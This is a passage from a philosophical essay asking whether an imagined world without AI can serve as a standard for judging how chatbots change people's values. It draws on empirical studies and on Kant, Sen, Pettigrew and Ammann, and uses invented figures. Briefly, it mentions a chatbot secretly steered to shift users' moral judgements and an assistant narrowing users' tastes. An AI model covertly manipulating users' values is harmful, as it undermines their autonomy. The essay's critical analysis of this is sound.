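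Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, try to compare the world before and after ChatGPT. They collected 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. Some date from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The rest date from the same months a year earlier, which they used to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. They scored the wording of each comment from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

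They conclude that ChatGPT made liberals more liberal by 0.0030 and conservatives more conservative by 0.0026 on a two-point scale. These shifts are tiny, but most comments are so close to neutral that the researchers calculate the change would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They also found that comments became less hostile.

| Change in average score after 30 November | Liberal-leaning users | Conservative-leaning users |
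|---|---|---|
| 2021, before ChatGPT | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022, when ChatGPT was released | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Estimated effect of ChatGPT | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |

Neither group moved much after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from assuming that, without the release, both groups would have moved towards the centre again, as they had the year before.

One reason to doubt that assumption is that Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to sound unusually liberal that autumn would be classified as liberal and would probably sound more moderate in December. This regression to the mean could again produce much of the first row without any change in anybody's politics. The researchers ran several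 checks, including treating earlier dates as ChatGPT's release date, and found no polarisation before the actual release. Those checks address other events, such as the midterm elections, better than they address regression to the mean. The study therefore shows how much a conclusion about AI can depend on which period researchers use to represent a world without it.

Evidence about language is stronger. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) covers 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted speech. It links ChatGPT's release to a rise in speakers' use of words that language models favour, using a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of comparison cases chosen to match the trend before the release. The result shows that AI can affect what people do when they are not using it, though picking up a chatbot's vocabulary is not the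 same as picking up its values.

### Bans and outages

When a government blocks a chatbot or its servers fail, its users suddenly have to manage without it. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and several teams used the ban to study work. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, estimates that productivity in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also finds that output fell considerably, but only briefly, because Italians found ways around the block.

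*Beyond Code* explains that when some people get round a ban, its measured effect is too small because the average includes people who never lost access. For example, if a quarter of the Italian developers had kept using ChatGPT, a fall of 8.7% across all of them would mean a fall of 11.6% among those who stopped.

Outages are harder to avoid but much shorter. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how small investors trade, comparing trading during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This method suits decisions that people make within minutes, but it would not suit values, because nobody who has come to trust a chatbot's moral advice over two years will lose that trust in an afternoon.

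Even a long ban would not recreate a world without AI if the effects of using it persisted. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested for lasting effects in 61 university students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks during a seven-day experiment. According to its full title, their creativity returned to its earlier level once they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. The sample was small and the tasks were not moral ones. But if values behaved in the same way, people's views during a ban would partly reflect AI's earlier effects on them.

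### Why a control group is not a world without AI

The Hong Kong trial compared one five-minute chatbot conversation with another, so even the control group talked to a chatbot. Participants had already been using generative AI for an average of nearly 26 months.

One writing experiment shows two ways AI can reach a control group. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial that allowed only some students to use AI for an essay. Detection software classified 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-generated, and the share was 22.2 percentage points higher in the group allowed to use AI. The researchers think the 6.6% probably combines false alarms, control students who used AI anyway, and students whose own style resembles AI writing, perhaps because they have read so much of it. Researchers can adjust for rule-breaking if they know how many control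 students used AI, but they cannot adjust in the same way for students who followed the rule and had already absorbed the style.

Values could spread in the same way. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or avoid it for a year, then measure their support for a moral principle on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, and nobody could observe the first one.

| Situation | Average support |
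|---|---|
| World without AI | 70 |
| Control group, whose schools, media and friends use AI | 60 |
| Chatbot users in the same society | 57 |

The researchers would correctly report that using the chatbot lowered support by 3 points. But support among users is 13 points lower than it would be in a world without AI. AI lowered support in both groups by the other 10 points through its effects on the society around them, so that drop cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

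The researchers can read the 3 points as the full effect of AI only if they assume no spillover, meaning that one person's values do not depend on whether other people use AI. That assumption fails here. Random assignment does not help, because it makes the two groups alike at the start but leaves both in the same society. A larger trial would only measure the 3 points more precisely. If support in a world without AI had been 50, the researchers would still measure a fall of 3 in the same trial, even though AI had raised support among users by 7.

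An estimate for a whole country based on the trial would miss the same 10 points. If half the population used chatbots, average support would be 58.5, which is 11.5 points below the world without AI. Multiplying the trial's result by the share of users would give a fall of only 1.5 points.

The 3 points are still the average effect of using the chatbot in the society where people now live, which can help a school decide whether to give it to a few pupils. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different chatbots, such as one that gives verdicts and one that sets out opposing arguments. Both groups would have the same surroundings, so a difference between them would be due to the chatbots. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could do something similar with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows some of its users.

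Researchers can measure some of the spillover by assigning whole communities instead of individuals. Suppose they persuaded a random selection of towns to keep chatbots out of schools, workplaces and homes for several years, and average support there settled at 64. Comparing those towns with chatbot users elsewhere, at 57, would reveal 7 of the 13 points. The remaining 6 would come from sources the towns could not shut out, such as national news, films and textbooks made elsewhere with AI, and from what residents had absorbed before the trial. In a real trial, researchers would know the 64 and the 57 but not the 70, so they could not tell how much of the effect they had missed.

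## Can the world without AI serve as a regulative ideal?

No trial can remove AI from a whole society's past, so nobody will measure the values of a world without it. This alone doesn't rule that world out as a standard, because people can use Kant's wise man as a standard without ever having met such a person. The world without AI still has to satisfy the other conditions that Kant's texts suggest for a regulative ideal.

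The world without AI is also unobservable for a different reason from Kant's ideas. Nobody could ever experience the complete series of causes, since there would always be another cause to look for. People in a world without AI could run surveys and publish the results, but we can't read them because history took another course. Since that world would be an ordinary place, we can learn something about those results from ordinary evidence, such as surveys from before 2022. But it is also easier to mistake this standard for a known object, because a figure such as "65% in the world without AI" looks like any other survey result.

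### Describing the missing world

People who use a regulative ideal must be able to state what it contains and the rule they used to arrive at it. "Take away AI" is too vague, but a researcher could make it precise. She might suppose that no company ever released a chatbot to the public, and that everything else stayed the same until the lack of chatbots changed how people acted. Another researcher might also take away the systems that rank social media posts. Perhaps 65% of people would believe in settling moral questions for themselves in the first world, and 74% in the second. Neither researcher would be mistaken, but each would have to say which world she meant. Someone who regulates chatbots probably needs the world that lacks only chatbots.

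Even so, this improves on Rousseau's natural man, because two people who adopt the same rule remove the same thing from history, even if they disagree about what would have followed.

Kant also held that an ideal must not copy the practice it is meant to judge. The world without AI leaves out AI's influence, so people can use it to judge how large that influence has been. But it keeps advertisers, party newspapers and the prejudices parents pass on to their children. Anyone who used it to judge whether a society's values were good would be using a standard that copies most of the influences that formed those values.

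### What people need it for

A regulative ideal must also be necessary for some judgement or inquiry. The history of the contraceptive pill shows why people might need to imagine a world without a particular technology. Van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) complicates the common view that the pill overturned a conservative sexual morality in the Netherlands, where it arrived in the early 1960s. Many Dutch people's personal values had already begun to shift. Condoms had existed for centuries, and some people might have accepted the new morality without the pill.

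But family doctors had hesitated to prescribe the earlier, unreliable contraceptives because they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable enough to change their minds. Women could also take it for medical reasons, or without planning to have sex, which made it less taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it.

To give an account like this, a historian has to ask whether doctors in a Netherlands without the pill would have stayed reluctant, and whether younger people would have changed the prevailing morality anyway. She does not need to know what percentage of people would have approved of sex before marriage.

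Van de Poel adds that explaining a value change and judging it are relatively independent. Someone who fully accepts his account of the pill can still call the new morality progress, regress or neither, or remain uncertain. People's reasons for changing may affect this judgement, but he doesn't think they settle it. So even if people need the world without AI to say how much AI has changed their values, they may not need it to judge whether the change was good.

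### Whether anyone can get closer to it

Kant's astronomers never saw nature as a single system, but they kept discovering more of its order. Whether research on the world without AI can make similar progress is disputable. An optimist can point out that keeping chatbots out of whole towns would reveal effects that an ordinary trial misses, and that larger and longer trials would reveal more. A pessimist can reply that the evidence is disappearing. Every year there are fewer communities that AI has barely touched, and the history that would have happened without AI depends on more choices that nobody made. Researchers might narrow the figure for 2025 to between 60% and 66% and still only be able to place the figure for 2045 between 30% and 80%. And if some questions about that history have no determinate answer, research can't get closer to one.

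Van de Poel's advice on method suggests that progress is most likely in explaining particular value changes. Following the sociologist Raymond Boudon, he thinks researchers should focus on these because no general law governs value changes and no single force, such as technology or class struggle, drives them all. He also thinks researchers should trace each change to what individual people did and why it made sense to them. On this advice, it is better to ask why teenagers in a certain city stopped asking their parents for moral advice, and whom they would have asked without chatbots, than to ask what AI has done to our values.

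A standard that guides action must be one people can approach by acting. Nobody can restore the missing history, even by banning AI. A government could still try to bring a particular value closer to what it would have been without AI, but it would first have to find out whether to raise or lower it. Kant's lawmaker doesn't have this difficulty. He knows that the perfect republic would give each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's, so he can tell which direction to move in without knowing how far he has to go.

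### Ranking two policies by distance

Even a standard that nobody can fully know must help people tell actual cases apart. In the invented case from the beginning, under policy A 58% of adults will believe in settling moral questions for themselves, and under policy B 52% will. Let w be the unknown percentage for the world without AI. The midpoint between the two policies is 55, so policy A's figure is closer to w if w is above 55, and policy B's is closer if w is below 55.

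| Missing figure | Distance of A | Distance of B | Nearer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2 | B, by 6 points |
| 55% | 3 | 3 | neither |
| 56% | 2 | 4 | A, by 2 points |
| 65% | 7 | 13 | A, by 6 points |
| 72% | 14 | 20 | A, by 6 points |

Suppose researchers can establish only that the missing figure is between 56% and 72%. The government can still rank the policies, because A is nearer throughout that range. If the range is 50% to 72%, it can't, because B is nearer at the lower end. Even if researchers narrowed the figure to between 54% and 56%, they would know far more about the world without AI but still not know which policy was nearer to it.

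The government could go further by assigning probabilities. If every figure from 50% to 72% were equally likely, the chance that A was nearer would be 17 in 22, or about 77%. But the government would have to defend treating the figures as equally likely. A person who thought moral independence was already declining before AI would give more weight to the lower ones.

A single average can also hide a divided society. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* draws attention to social polarisation and to individuals' experience of moral uncertainty. If half the population stood at 90% and the other half at 26%, the average would be 58%. By the measure used here, that society would be no distance from one where every group stood at 58%.

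With a second value, the ranking depends on how the values are weighted. Suppose the government also considers how many people think they have duties to strangers abroad, and the share would be 60% under A and 45% under B. Suppose too that researchers have somehow discovered that the figures for the world without AI are 65% for moral independence and 40% for duties to strangers.

| | Distance of A | Distance of B |
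|---|---|---|
| Moral independence | 7 | 13 |
| Duties to strangers | 20 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 27 | 18 |
| Total with independence counted three times | 41 | 44 |

B is nearer if the two values count equally, and A is nearer only if moral independence counts more than two and a half times as much as the other value. Even a complete description of the world without AI would not contain these weights, so they have to come from somewhere else.

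### Whether nearer is better

In the last example, the fact that more people recognise duties to strangers counts against A. The single-value case has a similar problem if the missing figure is 45%. Both policies would then leave people more independent than they would have been without AI, and B would be closer to the world without AI only because it had increased independence less. Someone who thinks moral independence is good has no reason to prefer B for that.

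People who treat nearness to the world without AI as good would have to assume that values develop well without AI's influence. But in that world, companies would still pay to make people want things, and governments would still spread propaganda. Some of its norms might not reflect what its people thought. Van de Poel discusses what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others accept it. In countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys show low support for female genital cutting, although the practice is widespread.

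AI might conceivably weaken a norm like that. People could ask a chatbot about the practice in private, learn that many of their neighbours shared their doubts, and begin to speak openly. Their society would have moved away from the world without AI, and few people would want to move it back.

Even if the values of a world without AI were admirable, a society that shared most of them could be worse than one that shared fewer, as Sen's wine example suggests.

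### The case for asking the question anyway

People could still use the world without AI more modestly, as an instruction to look for AI's contribution whenever values change. This use is regulative in Kant's sense, because they can follow the instruction without claiming that there is an exact amount to find.

The instruction is useful because people otherwise tend to stop at a convenient answer. An official who sees moral independence fall from 70% to 58% might say that societies always change, and a campaigner might blame AI for all 12 points. If they asked instead what would have happened without AI, they would have to look at earlier trends, places where AI spread late, and other possible causes, such as changes in schools.

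Imagining a world without AI can also expose changes that people have stopped noticing. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, give the example of glass office doors, which lead people to expect transparency at work and to value privacy less. Someone who has only worked behind glass may never think of this as a change, but she might if she asked how she would feel in an office with solid doors. People in the simulated society whose assistants held everyone back would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

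As the range from 56% to 72% showed, this kind of inquiry can sometimes rank two policies by how close they are to the world without AI, even before anyone knows the exact figure. A government could act on that ranking if it had an independent reason to stay near that world, such as wanting to avoid large changes that nobody had chosen.

### Who fills in the blank

The most serious danger is that people with an interest in the answer will choose the one that suits them. If 58% of people now believe in settling moral questions for themselves, an AI company can say that the share would have been 45% without AI, so its products raised it by 13 points. An opponent can say that it would have been 70%, so the products lowered it by 12. Both can cite real trends, and no one can survey a world without AI to show that either is wrong. Critics complained that Rousseau had filled the state of nature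 with his own preferences. People who describe the world without AI could do the same, and they may also have money at stake.

Honest researchers can go wrong too. The Reddit study's estimate of ChatGPT's effect rested almost entirely on one doubtful assumption about what would have happened without ChatGPT. If a government published "65%" as the level of moral independence in the world without AI and set targets by it, it would be using the idea constitutively, treating a figure that depends on its statisticians' assumptions as a fact about a known society.

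A published range is less misleading if researchers state which world they mean, what they assumed and what evidence would change their minds. Kant's warning doesn't forbid such estimates, because ordinary evidence bears on the world without AI but not on the complete series of causes. But the caveats can easily get lost, since a newspaper that receives "between 50% and 72%, depending on the assumptions" may well print only the midpoint, 61%.

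A machine that could calculate the figure perfectly would remove the uncertainty but not every objection. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even if an AI could foresee all of people's responses to its own deployment, people would still need recognised procedures for challenging its decisions, contributing what only they know and demanding reasons. On this view, a correct prediction would not by itself entitle anyone to set a society's values.

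### Could people accept how their values changed?

Perhaps people can judge a change in values without referring to the world without AI, by asking whether those affected could accept how the change came about. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) sets out a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle must concern how it affects a person, belong to one individual rather than add up many people's objections, and be one that anyone in the same position would have.

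Scanlon's test is about actions in general, but someone could apply it to how AI companies influence people. Any user could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company change its users' values by methods that work only if users don't notice, because she would have no chance to resist or reply. It would be much harder to reject a principle that lets a chatbot offer accurate arguments that users can check and answer. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to shift customers' moral judgements, as the researchers did with participants in the Hong Kong trial, the customers could object to the secrecy whichever way their judgements moved. They wouldn't need to know what they would have thought in a world without AI.

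People often already have preferences about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. They cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it interferes with autonomy, and another that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They also describe a proposal for audits that would identify the mechanisms changing people's behaviour and preferences, and remove those that people would not want. An auditor could do this for a chatbot by examining its instructions and conversations.

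The test still involves hypothetical claims. People who can't negotiate may have to imagine what everyone affected could accept, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that developers could align AI systems with norms people would agree on, as well as norms they have agreed on. Waldron's doubt about the authority of choices that nobody made applies to any prediction about what people would accept. But this prediction concerns living people and a specific proposal, so researchers can often check it by asking them, without having to reconstruct decades of missing history.

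A harder problem is that AI may have changed the people who do the accepting. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues similarly that if a system shapes what people want, satisfying their revealed preferences shapes them instead of serving them. A system that made its users more trusting would also make its own methods easier for them to accept. Scanlon requires that objections apply to anybody in the same position, which gives some protection, because an objection to secrecy still holds when one user stops caring about it. But if everyone stopped caring, perhaps nobody would think of raising it. To detect that, someone would have to compare users' reactions with those of people AI had influenced less, which is a small part of the comparison the test was supposed to avoid.

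### Ammann's three jazz lovers

Another substitute is to examine how much control people had while their values were changing. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) opens a series of essays on this subject by arguing that human values are malleable. Later in the series, she uses the example of three people who come to love jazz to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them a lot of videos about its joys, and within a few weeks they are obsessed.

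Since all three end up with the same love of jazz, any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann thinks legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult deliberately undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Nobody coerced Finley, but they didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the company chose its recommendations largely for profit and may have exploited compulsive habits. Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

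She presents this account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, which are hard cases for it. A small child who learns at school that other people's feelings matter did not choose the lesson and could not leave. Most people would still call the change legitimate, so control by the person who changes can't be the only thing that counts toward legitimacy.

Whether Elsa could have left the cult is itself a question about something that didn't happen. But it concerns her abilities in the actual world, and there is evidence about it, such as what happened to other members who tried to leave. Answering it doesn't require knowing what she would have valued in a world without cults.

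The counterfactual matters more when Ammann discusses prevention. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop version of her argument, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes an assistant that gets better at predicting what a person wants to eat by narrowing their tastes to burgers and fries, when they might occasionally have explored new dishes. Saying that the assistant prevented a change implies that the person would otherwise have explored more, or at least could have. A trial in which some people went without the assistant could test this. But if restaurants responded to these narrower tastes by dropping their other dishes, people without the assistant would also have less to explore, and the trial would underestimate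 its effect. The relevant comparison would then be with a society in which few people had such assistants.

In a comment on the same essay, one of the researchers behind the random-feed model proposes making the counterfactual central and judging an AI system's actions by a person's natural preferences. The researcher concedes that this might prevent beneficial and legitimate changes, but says it would at least guarantee that the system's effect was not arbitrarily bad.

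A variation on Daniel's story shows how much this would exclude. Suppose he had asked an AI tutor to help him understand jazz, and would have given up without it. Judged by the values he would have had on his own, the lessons were hours of boring music, but on Ammann's account they were legitimate because he asked for them and could stop. The promised guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the assistant that kept pushing Derek to write poetry followed his natural preferences and made him miserable.

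### Values as tools for new problems

Van de Poel and Kudina's view of values, which starts from the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952), makes it harder to treat the values of any other world as a standard. They define values as "evaluative devices" that people carry over from earlier experiences and partly share. People use them to notice what is at stake in a situation, judge it and find a response. If the old values don't help, people may revise them or develop new ones.

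The process begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. When Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, in 2013, it assured wearers that they would control their own data. This didn't help bystanders, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming. They began to describe privacy differently, for instance as being left alone in public. Van de Poel and Kudina use the term "value dynamism" for a reinterpretation that stays with one case, and "value adaptation" for one that spreads to other situations. Their example of adaptation is the right to be forgotten, which gained legal recognition in Europe in 2014 after people had lost jobs because of old material online. In "value emergence", people develop a new value because the existing ones can't deal with the problem, as happened with sustainability.

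Van de Poel discusses an example closer to AI, explainability, in his summary of the paper, *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022). People began to value explainability because they couldn't see how machine-learning systems reached their conclusions. Suppose 60% of people now think a bank should have to explain why its software refused them a loan, and 5% would think so in a world without AI, where few people had met the problem. The 55-point gap looks more like a sensible response to something new than a distortion, but if we measured distortion by distance from the world without AI, it would be one of the largest AI had produced.

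Their account also makes AI's share of a change harder to work out. They hold that technology doesn't directly cause value change but creates situations that lead people to reconsider their values. If explainability would have become a value only with both opaque software and public debate about it, removing either would remove the whole change. Each would then account for all 55 points, so their shares would add up to more than the total. A comparison with the world without AI would show what AI made possible, but it would be wrong to infer that people's own reasoning had contributed nothing.

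According to van de Poel and Kudina, people judge a revised value partly by whether it helps to resolve the situation that troubled them, and the values they use to judge it may themselves change along the way. They don't need to picture a society in which the technology never existed. But they may need to do so to say whether a value is new. Reviewers pointed out that a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that it is debatable whether the right to be forgotten was a new value, an adapted one or an old one reinterpreted for the internet. To settle how much the internet contributed, they would have to consider how the older idea might have developed without it.

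A deeper difficulty arises if the technology affects the unease that starts the process. People who have asked chatbots for moral verdicts since childhood may feel no unease about the habit. They would then have no indeterminate situation to resolve and no occasion to reconsider their values, unless somebody asked whether people who grew up without chatbots would have been troubled by it.

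## Can pairwise comparisons do the work alone?

A government that regulates chatbots can choose only among policies it could carry out, and none of them would produce a world without AI. It might therefore ask which policy is better instead of how far each one takes people from that world. Sen's argument that people can often rank two options without referring to a third supports this approach. But in his examples, such as mountains and medical insurance, the choice does not change people's standards, whereas a policy on AI may change the standards by which people later judge it.

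### Comparing policies directly

Suppose the government adds a third policy, C, to A and B, and compares all three on freedom, honesty and diversity of view. It measures freedom by how many users could easily stop using their chatbot, honesty by how many paid recommendations the chatbot discloses, and diversity by how many opposing positions a typical user meets in a month. The figures are invented.

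| Policy | Users who could easily stop | Paid recommendations disclosed | Positions met in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 4 |
| B | 70% | 90% | 6 |
| C | 60% | 75% | 3 |

A and B are both better than C on every measure. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) calls this dominance, meaning that one option has more of something valuable than another and no less of anything else valuable. The government can rank A and B above C without knowing the figures for a world without AI. Two of the three measures wouldn't apply there, because nobody could stop using a chatbot or receive a paid recommendation from one.

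These measures concern what people can do, not how satisfied they are. Sen argues for this focus with an example of two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism leave him more undernourished than the other. Sen says the richer man doesn't have the higher standard of living, because that depends on the life people lead, not the goods they have. Similarly, someone might own a dozen AI assistants and never come across a good argument against her own views.

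Dominance can't rank A against B, because A gives people more freedom and B gives them more diversity. Someone has to decide how much freedom one more position is worth. If the answer is less than five percentage points, A is better, and if it is more, B is better.

### Judges who have adapted

People's answers to that question may depend on which policy they have lived under. Suppose that after ten years under A, people would come to value highly being able to walk away from a chatbot, and would think one more position is worth 3 points of freedom. After ten years under B, they would come to enjoy argument and would think one more position is worth 8 points.

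| Judges | Value of A's extra freedom | Value of B's two extra positions | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have lived under A | 10 | 6 | A, by 4 |
| People who have lived under B | 10 | 16 | B, by 6 |

Whichever policy the government chooses, people surveyed ten years later will prefer it. This can happen without anyone deceiving them, just as people who grow up in a port and people who grow up on farms may each prefer their own way of life. But the survey would be poor evidence that the government had chosen well.

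Sen describes a more troubling case, a man who is poor, ill, exploited and overworked, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen denies that the man's satisfaction means he is doing well. Sen also argues that people who have lost hope stop desiring what they can't get because they fear disappointment, though they may still value it. Someone can say without contradiction that she values something but has learnt to be happy without it. A survey about AI that measured only satisfaction would miss what people still value but have learnt to live without.

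Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences, a term that comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster means an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less isn't forming adaptive preferences in this sense.

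Elster uses the fox to criticise theories that judge social arrangements only by people's preferences. Under such a theory, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Suppose policy B lets hospitals replace counsellors with chatbots, and patients soon say that they never much wanted to talk to a person. If they say so because the counsellors have gone, their view can't justify the policy.

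To find out, the hospitals could offer some patients a counsellor again and see whether they came to want one. This tests only a small counterfactual, about a single service. It may take time, because people don't give up old expectations at once. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women who had taken part in a government consciousness-raising programme. When someone asked what had changed most in their lives, they immediately answered that they were cleaner. Nussbaum thinks the programme had challenged preferences they had long taken for granted. She uses an account of what people should be able to do and be to criticise preferences that come from habit, fear and low expectations. This standard doesn't change as the people she studies adapt, but it doesn't describe how their history would otherwise have gone.

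IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist* (2011), a blog post from a British free-market think tank, objects that Sen's doubts about people's choices lead towards a dangerous paternalism. The danger is real here, because an official who disliked what people said about AI could dismiss any answer as adapted. Sen's test leaves the judgement with the person, because it depends on what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection". Nobody can observe that directly, but a government can check whether people know what the alternatives are, have heard the case for them and can disagree without being punished. These checks are less reassuring if people have got used to relying on chatbots to reflect for them.

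### Weighing present and future judges

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes the same difficulty within a single life. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now prefers conservation work, which leaves more room for independence, but she knows police training tends to make people value conformity. Pettigrew gives her these scores.

| Career | Score by her present values | Score by the values she would have later |
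|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average score. Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. The police career then scores

3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

which is more than 5 if α is less than 5/7. She should join the police unless her present values count for more than about 71% of the decision.

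This method doesn't treat later approval as enough to justify a choice. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel knows she will be equally enthusiastic about whichever she reads. He concludes that her present preference should decide, because the two future enthusiasms cancel out. He is writing about individuals, but the argument could be extended to A and B. If people would come to approve equally strongly of either policy, the preferences of the people choosing today could break the tie.

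But future approval may differ between policies, and a policy could then win by making people easy to please. Pettigrew discusses this problem as the Stoic Objection. Someone in an oppressive society can campaign against the oppression or learn to value it. With invented scores, his reasoning might look like this.

| Choice | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
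| Campaign against the oppression | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learn to value it | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 |

If all three selves have equal weight, the person should learn to value the oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that people might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, and he would generally give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the person's present ones. If the future self got 10% of the weight and the other two got 45% each, learning to value the oppression would score 3.6, well below 6.

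To support this, Pettigrew borrows a story from Parfit. A young Russian count with socialist ideals arranges to give the peasants the land he will inherit. He makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the gift if he loses his ideals, and years later he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. But most readers probably side with the peasants anyway. If the young count had been selfish and the older one generous, few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. How close two selves are in their values doesn't show which self has better values.

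### Ten small steps

Giving most weight to present values also fails to protect anything if "present" means the time of each new decision. Suppose that 70% of people in a country believe in settling moral questions for themselves. Each year a company offers a more convenient assistant that would lower the figure by 2 points. The people living at the time decide whether to allow it, and they think the convenience is worth a fall of up to 3 points from the current figure. The people living at the start would accept no figure below 60%.

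| Step | Support afterwards | Fall at this step | Judges at the time | Original judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 2 points | accept | accept |
| 5 | 60% | 2 points | accept | accept |
| 6 | 58% | 2 points | accept | reject |
| 10 | 50% | 2 points | accept | reject |

After step n, support is (70 − 2n)%, so it first drops below 60% at the sixth step. That step is no larger than the five before it, and the people living then have no more reason to refuse it than people had to refuse the earlier ones. All ten steps pass, but from the sixth onwards the original judges would reject the result.

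People compared each pair of options correctly, but they were judging whether each change was small enough, and ten small changes can add up to a large one. The original judges would have rejected the total change if they had compared 70% and 50% directly, but by the tenth step they are no longer the ones deciding.

A surveyor can compare two of Sen's mountains without knowing the height of Everest, but her unit of length must stay the same for both measurements. The judges in this example measure each decline from a new starting point. They can make these comparisons without an ideal or a world without AI, but they can't detect the total change unless something stays fixed.

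The example doesn't show that the change is bad. If the declining belief had been that wives should obey their husbands, most readers would be glad that nobody had let the original judges stop the decline at 60%.

The example also doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused. Perhaps support would have fallen to 52% by the tenth year without any assistants. AI would then account for only 2 of the 20 points, but the original judges would object to 52% just as they object to 50%. To judge whether people have gone further than their predecessors would have accepted, we can use a record of what those predecessors thought. We need the figure for the world without AI only to judge whether AI is to blame.

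### Comparing whole paths

One way to prevent drift is to compare whole paths instead of single steps, much as Simmons wanted reformers to consider whether a small gain would block a larger one. At the start, the government could set out three paths: no new assistants, five, or all ten. The original judges could then allow five steps, which end at 60%, and rule out ten.

This works only if the government can foresee where the steps lead, and the later assistants may not have been invented yet. Even with perfect forecasts, the plan can fail when new judges take over. Suppose that every generation would accept a total fall of 10 points from the level it inherits. The first would plan to stop at 60%. But the next generation, starting at 60%, could plan to stop at 50%, and the one after that at 40%, so planning further ahead makes the steps longer but doesn't stop the drift.

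Pettigrew notices a similar instability in individuals. If the weights a person gives to her various selves change over time, her preferences between two options will probably change too. She may then make a series of choices that leaves her worse off than another series she could have made from the start. Fixed weights would prevent this, and the only really principled ones he can find are equal weights. But equal weights lead back to the Stoic Objection, and he concludes that it isn't irrational for a person's weights to change.

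A government could stop the drift by writing the 60% limit into law. This would give a fixed reference point based on the values of actual people on a known date, without requiring any estimate of a world without AI. But it could do harm if the original judges were wrong. A permanent limit on moral change looks much like the law Kant rejected, which would have fixed religious doctrines for good. A milder law could require officials to publish the total change since the first survey alongside the change expected from each new policy. At the sixth step, people would then see the total fall of 12 points as well as the new policy's 2, and could still allow the policy.

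### Keeping earlier people among the judges

Earlier people's values could also count without being decisive. Pettigrew thinks that values a person has given up can still matter in her decisions, though some philosophers, including Richard Brandt, think they should count for nothing. Pettigrew begins with a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and wanted her to go to university. After her grandmother dies, Roshni is leaning slightly against going. It seems reasonable for her to go because her grandmother wanted her to.

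Pettigrew says the same about Blandine, who spent years practising music to express emotions in a band. Then she lost interest and came to care about particle physics instead. Her earlier self gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without that work she would not have a university place now. Pettigrew thinks she may therefore give some weight to what that earlier self wanted. He goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from others' sacrifices are obliged to take the preferences of those who made them into account.

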